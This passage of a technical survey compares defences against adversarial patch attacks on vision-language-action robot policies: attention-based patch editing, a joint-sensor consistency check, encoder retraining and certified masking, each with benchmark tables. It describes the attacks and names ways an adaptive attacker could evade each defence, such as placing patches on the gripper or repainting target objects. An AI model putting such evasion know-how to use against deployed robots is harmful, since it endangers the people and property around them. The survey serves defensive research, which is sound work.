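If $Z_i$ is the steadiness score of image cell $i$ and $G_i$ says how much of the cell the robot covers, from 0 to 1, the second step computes

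$$E_i=\frac{Z_i\,e^{-G_i}}{\sum_j Z_j}.$$

A cell that the robot covers completely keeps 37% of its score. The fourth step ranks the edits by

$$J=r+0.3\,\frac{\Delta H}{s+|\Delta H|},$$

where $r$ is the share of the region's attention that the edit removes, $\Delta H$ is the drop in the policy's uncertainty about its next action, and $s$ is the usual variation in that uncertainty. The second term can't exceed 0.3, so attention mostly decides the ranking. An edit also counts only if a different kind of edit to the same region leaves attention over the rest of the scene much the same.

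The full search runs every 20 control steps. It rescores recent edits on the current image and compares them with new ones. Between searches, the chosen edit stays in place unless the arm moves into the edited region or the policy stops producing usable actions. Success under UADA was 52.9% with the full method, but 4.2% when Zhu and colleagues searched afresh at every step with no memory of earlier edits.

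The table shows OpenVLA's average success over the four LIBERO suites, with 240 rollouts for each patch and 80 without one.

| Patch | No defence | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 67.5% |
| Plain grey | 67.9% | 59.2% |
| UADA's pixels, shuffled | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| UADA | 0% | 52.9% |
| EDPA | 3.3% | 53.8% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0% | 54.6% |
| UPA | 8.8% | 38.3% |

The defence recovers most of the lost success under three of the four attacks. Its main drawback is on the Long suite, where success without a patch dropped from 10 of 20 rollouts to 6. This drop could be chance, but success on Long also fell by 25 percentage points with each of the two harmless patches, in 60 rollouts per condition.

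PAD, a patch remover designed for image recognition, looks for regions that don't fit the image statistically, refines their outlines with a segmentation network and blacks them out. Under UADA, it raised the success rate to 40.8%, 12 percentage points below RECLAIM. It averaged 2.42 seconds per control step, compared with 0.55 seconds for RECLAIM and 0.27 seconds for the undefended policy.

RECLAIM's average decision time does not reflect its long pauses. An ordinary step takes 0.26 seconds, but a full search takes 5.85 seconds. The simulator pauses during the search, whereas a real arm would move for about five seconds and then either wait for nearly six or keep moving based on an outdated edit.

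Zhu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows the defence. Such an attacker could put the patch on the gripper, as in *DRIFT*, because the defence discounts attention there and screens out regions that overlap the robot. Zhu and colleagues also tested only flat patches at fixed image positions. If an attacker repainted a bowl instead, a successful edit by the defence would hide the object that the robot has to pick up. On NORA, another VLA, success under UADA rose only from 37.1% to 40.1%, which could be chance.

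### Checking the image against the joint sensors

A patch can change where the policy sees the arm, but it can't change the readings of the joint sensors. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use this to detect attacks. They first collect the encoder's features for the robot and for the background from clean images. For each new image, they compute how robot-like each tile looks and compare the result with the arm's true position:

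$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\,d_k^2}.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is tile $k$'s share of the total robot-likeness, and $d_k$ is the tile's distance from the nearest tile where the arm should be. If 80% of the robot-likeness lies on the arm and 20% on a patch ten tiles away, $D$ is $\sqrt{0.2\times 100}$, or about 4.5 tiles. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the method blocks the encoder's attention to the tiles that contribute most, one at a time, until $D$ falls below the threshold or a limit is reached.

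With this defence, OpenVLA's average success under UADA rose from 0% to 64%, and its success without a patch stayed at 68%. A real WidowX arm put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a UPA patch, and 16 of 20 with the patch and the defence.

Jiahao Wang and colleagues also gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector by adding $D$ to UADA's objective. When the attacker put little weight on $D$, the patch still worked but the detector detected it. With more weight, the patch became harder to detect but did little more harm than random noise. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one attack on one policy and one suite.

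The paper acknowledges that the defence would miss an attack that changes the policy's perception of the objects but not of the robot. That probably includes many repainted objects, and the detector would also miss an ordinary distractor that resembles the target.

*Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) presents another run-time defence. Whenever a small detector is triggered by an attack, the defence weakens an internal feature of the policy that switches on when a UADA patch is visible. With a patch that appeared ten times per rollout, π0.5's success on Long rose from 26.0% to 32.4%. The other three gains were at most 2.4 points. On SmolVLA, success without a patch fell from 41.4% to 36.6%, a larger loss than the gain under attack. Horiba and colleagues left unseen attacks and real robots to future work.

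### Retraining the vision encoder

Retraining adds no computation while the robot runs, so it fits any control cycle that the original policy fits. Xu and colleagues, who introduced EDPA, also proposed a defence that retrains only OpenVLA's vision encoder. If $E_0$ is the original encoder, $E$ the new one, $v$ a clean image and $v\oplus\delta$ the same image with a patch, training minimizes

$$\tfrac12\big\|E(v)-E_0(v)\big\|^2+\tfrac12\big\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\big\|^2.$$

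The first term keeps the features of clean images unchanged, so the rest of the policy can still use them. The second makes the encoder produce the same features for a patched image as for the clean one. During training, the attack keeps optimizing the patch against the current encoder and restarts from random pixels every 1,000 updates.

*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (SARF; Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a later defence, adds a condition on attention by training the encoder so that the tokens that determine the action attend to the same parts of a patched image as they would in a clean one. The paper also introduces an attack, AGSD, that pulls this attention onto the patch.

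The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites. Xu and colleagues trained their encoder only on EDPA patches, so UADA, UPA and AGSD patches were not in its training data.

| Patch | Original encoder | Xu and colleagues' defence | SARF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| Random | 46.7% | 27.2% | 24.6% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% | 27.4% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% | 26.8% |
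| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% | 26.0% |
| AGSD | 100% | 96.6% | 28.6% |

Xu and colleagues' defence only slightly reduces performance on clean tasks and removes nearly all the harm from a random patch, but it helps much less against optimized patches. On the Long tasks, the robot still failed in 91% of rollouts under EDPA, even though the encoder had been trained on that attack. The defence gives almost no protection against AGSD.

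The published comparison probably exaggerates SARF's large lead over the older defence. The SARF paper's figures for that defence under EDPA, UADA and UPA match Xu and colleagues' published results to the decimal. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, reports that OpenVLA with the older defence succeeded in 60% of Goal rollouts under EDPA, compared with 26% in the original paper. SARF reached 75%, so its lead shrinks from about 49 points to 14.

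#### New patches against the retrained encoder

Xu and colleagues report no test in which the attacker optimized a new patch against the finished encoder. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* reports such a test for OpenVLA-OFT, using the same number of optimization steps as for the original patches.

| Suite | Original encoder | Retrained, old patches | Retrained, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|
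| Goal | 22.2% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Long | 10.0% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

These are success rates with a patch in both camera views. On Goal, the defence keeps most of its benefit against the new patches, but on Long it loses more than half of it. An attacker might do better still by optimizing the patches for both cameras together, since the researchers optimized them separately. Jiang had tried similar retraining on Diffusion Policy. It helped against a weak patch but mostly failed against a stronger one.

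SARF's AGSD result includes new patches optimized against the retrained model, and the failure rate was only 5 percentage points higher than without a patch. But AGSD works by capturing attention, which SARF trains the encoder to resist. Removing the attention term from SARF's loss raised the failure rate under AGSD on Spatial from 17.0% to 87.5%. The paper doesn't report tests with UADA or EDPA patches optimized against SARF, which might disrupt the actions without capturing attention.

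Both defences also helped on a real PiPER arm with a printed AGSD patch, in trials that varied the camera's position and distance. The patch cut average success from 72% to 23% over three tasks, with 100 trials per task and condition. Xu and colleagues' defence raised it to 41%, and SARF raised it to 65%. Neither paper tested its defence on repainted objects, and the SARF team left clutter and distractors to future work.

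#### A second camera and borrowed defences

A second camera offers some protection by itself, but much less if the attacker can put patches in both views. On Long, undefended OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 68.4% of rollouts when the patch appeared only in the fixed camera's view and 48.2% when it appeared only in the wrist camera's. With patches in both views, success fell to 10.0%.

Retraining an encoder for every new task is expensive, so the same study tried to reuse the result. Suppose that training on source task $i$ changes the encoder's weights by $\Delta_i$. The researchers average these changes over two tasks, rescale the average $\bar\Delta$ to the typical size of a single change, and add it to the encoder for a third task:

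$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\frac{\tfrac12\big(\|\Delta_1\|+\|\Delta_2\|\big)}{\|\bar\Delta\|}\,\bar\Delta.$$

The rescaling matters because the two changes are nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity 0.09), so averaging shortens them. On Long, the borrowed defence gave 79.4% success under the old patches and 46.6% under new ones, about as good as retraining on the task itself. On a real PiPER arm controlled by π0, it raised success under a printed EDPA patch from 20% to 46%, compared with 68% without a patch. The borrowed defence also inherits the original's weaknesses. When it came from Xu and colleagues' method, OpenVLA succeeded in at most 2% of rollouts under AGSD.

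### Why certificates for classifiers don't carry over

A certified defence has a proof that covers every possible patch up to a given size. PatchCleanser, published in 2022, is a certified defence for image classifiers. It covers parts of the image with masks, arranged so that at least one of them hides any patch of the permitted size. If the classifier correctly labels a clean image under every pair of masks, the method can recover that label when any such patch is added.

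That proof requires labels to match exactly. A policy's actions are continuous, and hiding part of the table may shift the gripper by a few millimetres even without a patch, so the predictions almost never match. There is also no single correct action to recover. A guarantee for one image covers only one action chunk, and the robot's next image depends on the result of that chunk.

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, replace exact agreement with a tolerance. At each prediction, the method works as follows:

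1. Cover part of the image with mask $i$ and let the policy predict an action chunk $A_i$.
2. Add each second mask $j$ in turn and predict $A_{i,j}$.
3. Divide the difference between $A_{i,j}$ and $A_i$ by $Q_{i,j}$, a typical difference for the same pair of masks on clean images.
4. Execute $A_i$ if the largest of these ratios is at most $\tau$. Otherwise, try another first mask.

In symbols, with $d$ as the distance between two chunks, the condition is

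$$\max_j\frac{d(A_{i,j},A_i)}{Q_{i,j}}\le\tau.$$

The proof relies on one of the second masks, $j^*$, which hides the patch completely. The prediction $A_{i,j^*}$ therefore comes from an image without the patch. Since $A_i$ passed the comparison with every second mask, it must be close to that clean prediction, and the defender doesn't need to know which mask is $j^*$.

The proof holds for any colours, lighting or viewing angle, even if the patch moves between images, so camera motion and printing don't affect it as long as the patch stays small enough in every view. A rollout receives a certificate only if all its predictions pass. The proof also assumes the policy always gives the same output for the same input, so a flow-matching policy would have to start from the same noise each time.

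### What the certificate covers

The certificate shows that the robot's actions stayed within a tolerance of the actions predicted without the patch. It would also show that the robot completed its task only if the policy always succeeded when its actions stayed within that tolerance. *CertVLA* therefore reports both the share of rollouts that succeeded and the share that succeeded and also received a certificate. The averages below cover the four LIBERO suites.

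| Policy | Patch: succeeded | Patch: also certified | Texture: succeeded | Texture: also certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained with masks | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

These are strong results, and this is the only one of these defences tested on repainted objects. But a certificate means less for a texture, because the mask that hides the attack also hides the whole painted object. The "clean" prediction then comes from an image in which the robot can't see what it has to grasp.

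The certification rates are also surprisingly high. Hui Lu and colleagues chose $\tau$ to guarantee a new clean rollout only a 50% chance of passing. If the calibration rollouts resembled the test rollouts, roughly half should pass, yet OpenVLA-OFT received certificates in 98% of attacked rollouts on Spatial. The test rollouts must have differed from the calibration rollouts in some way that made them more likely to pass.

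The masks are guaranteed to cover patches only up to a fixed size. To cover every patch with sides of $P$ pixels, masks with sides of $M$ pixels must lie at most $M-P+1$ pixels apart. Masks of 75 pixels, spaced 38 pixels apart, cover any patch of up to 38 pixels, which is about 3% of the area of a 224-pixel image. Many attacks on OpenVLA use larger patches of 50 pixels, and an adversarial tablecloth can fill more than half of the wrist camera's view. Certifying against larger patches lowered both success and certification rates.

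Speed is another obstacle. In tests with a grid of 64 masks, accepting one action chunk requires about 65 runs of the policy, even if the first mask passes. Zhu and colleagues measured 0.27 seconds for one OpenVLA prediction. At that speed, accepting a chunk would take about 17 seconds without parallel processing. The main text of *CertVLA* gives no decision times.

On a real Piper arm, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 rollouts without a patch, 4 of 10 with a patch, and 6 of 10 with both the patch and the defence. Three of those six successes received a certificate. The defence's improvement of two rollouts could easily be due to chance.
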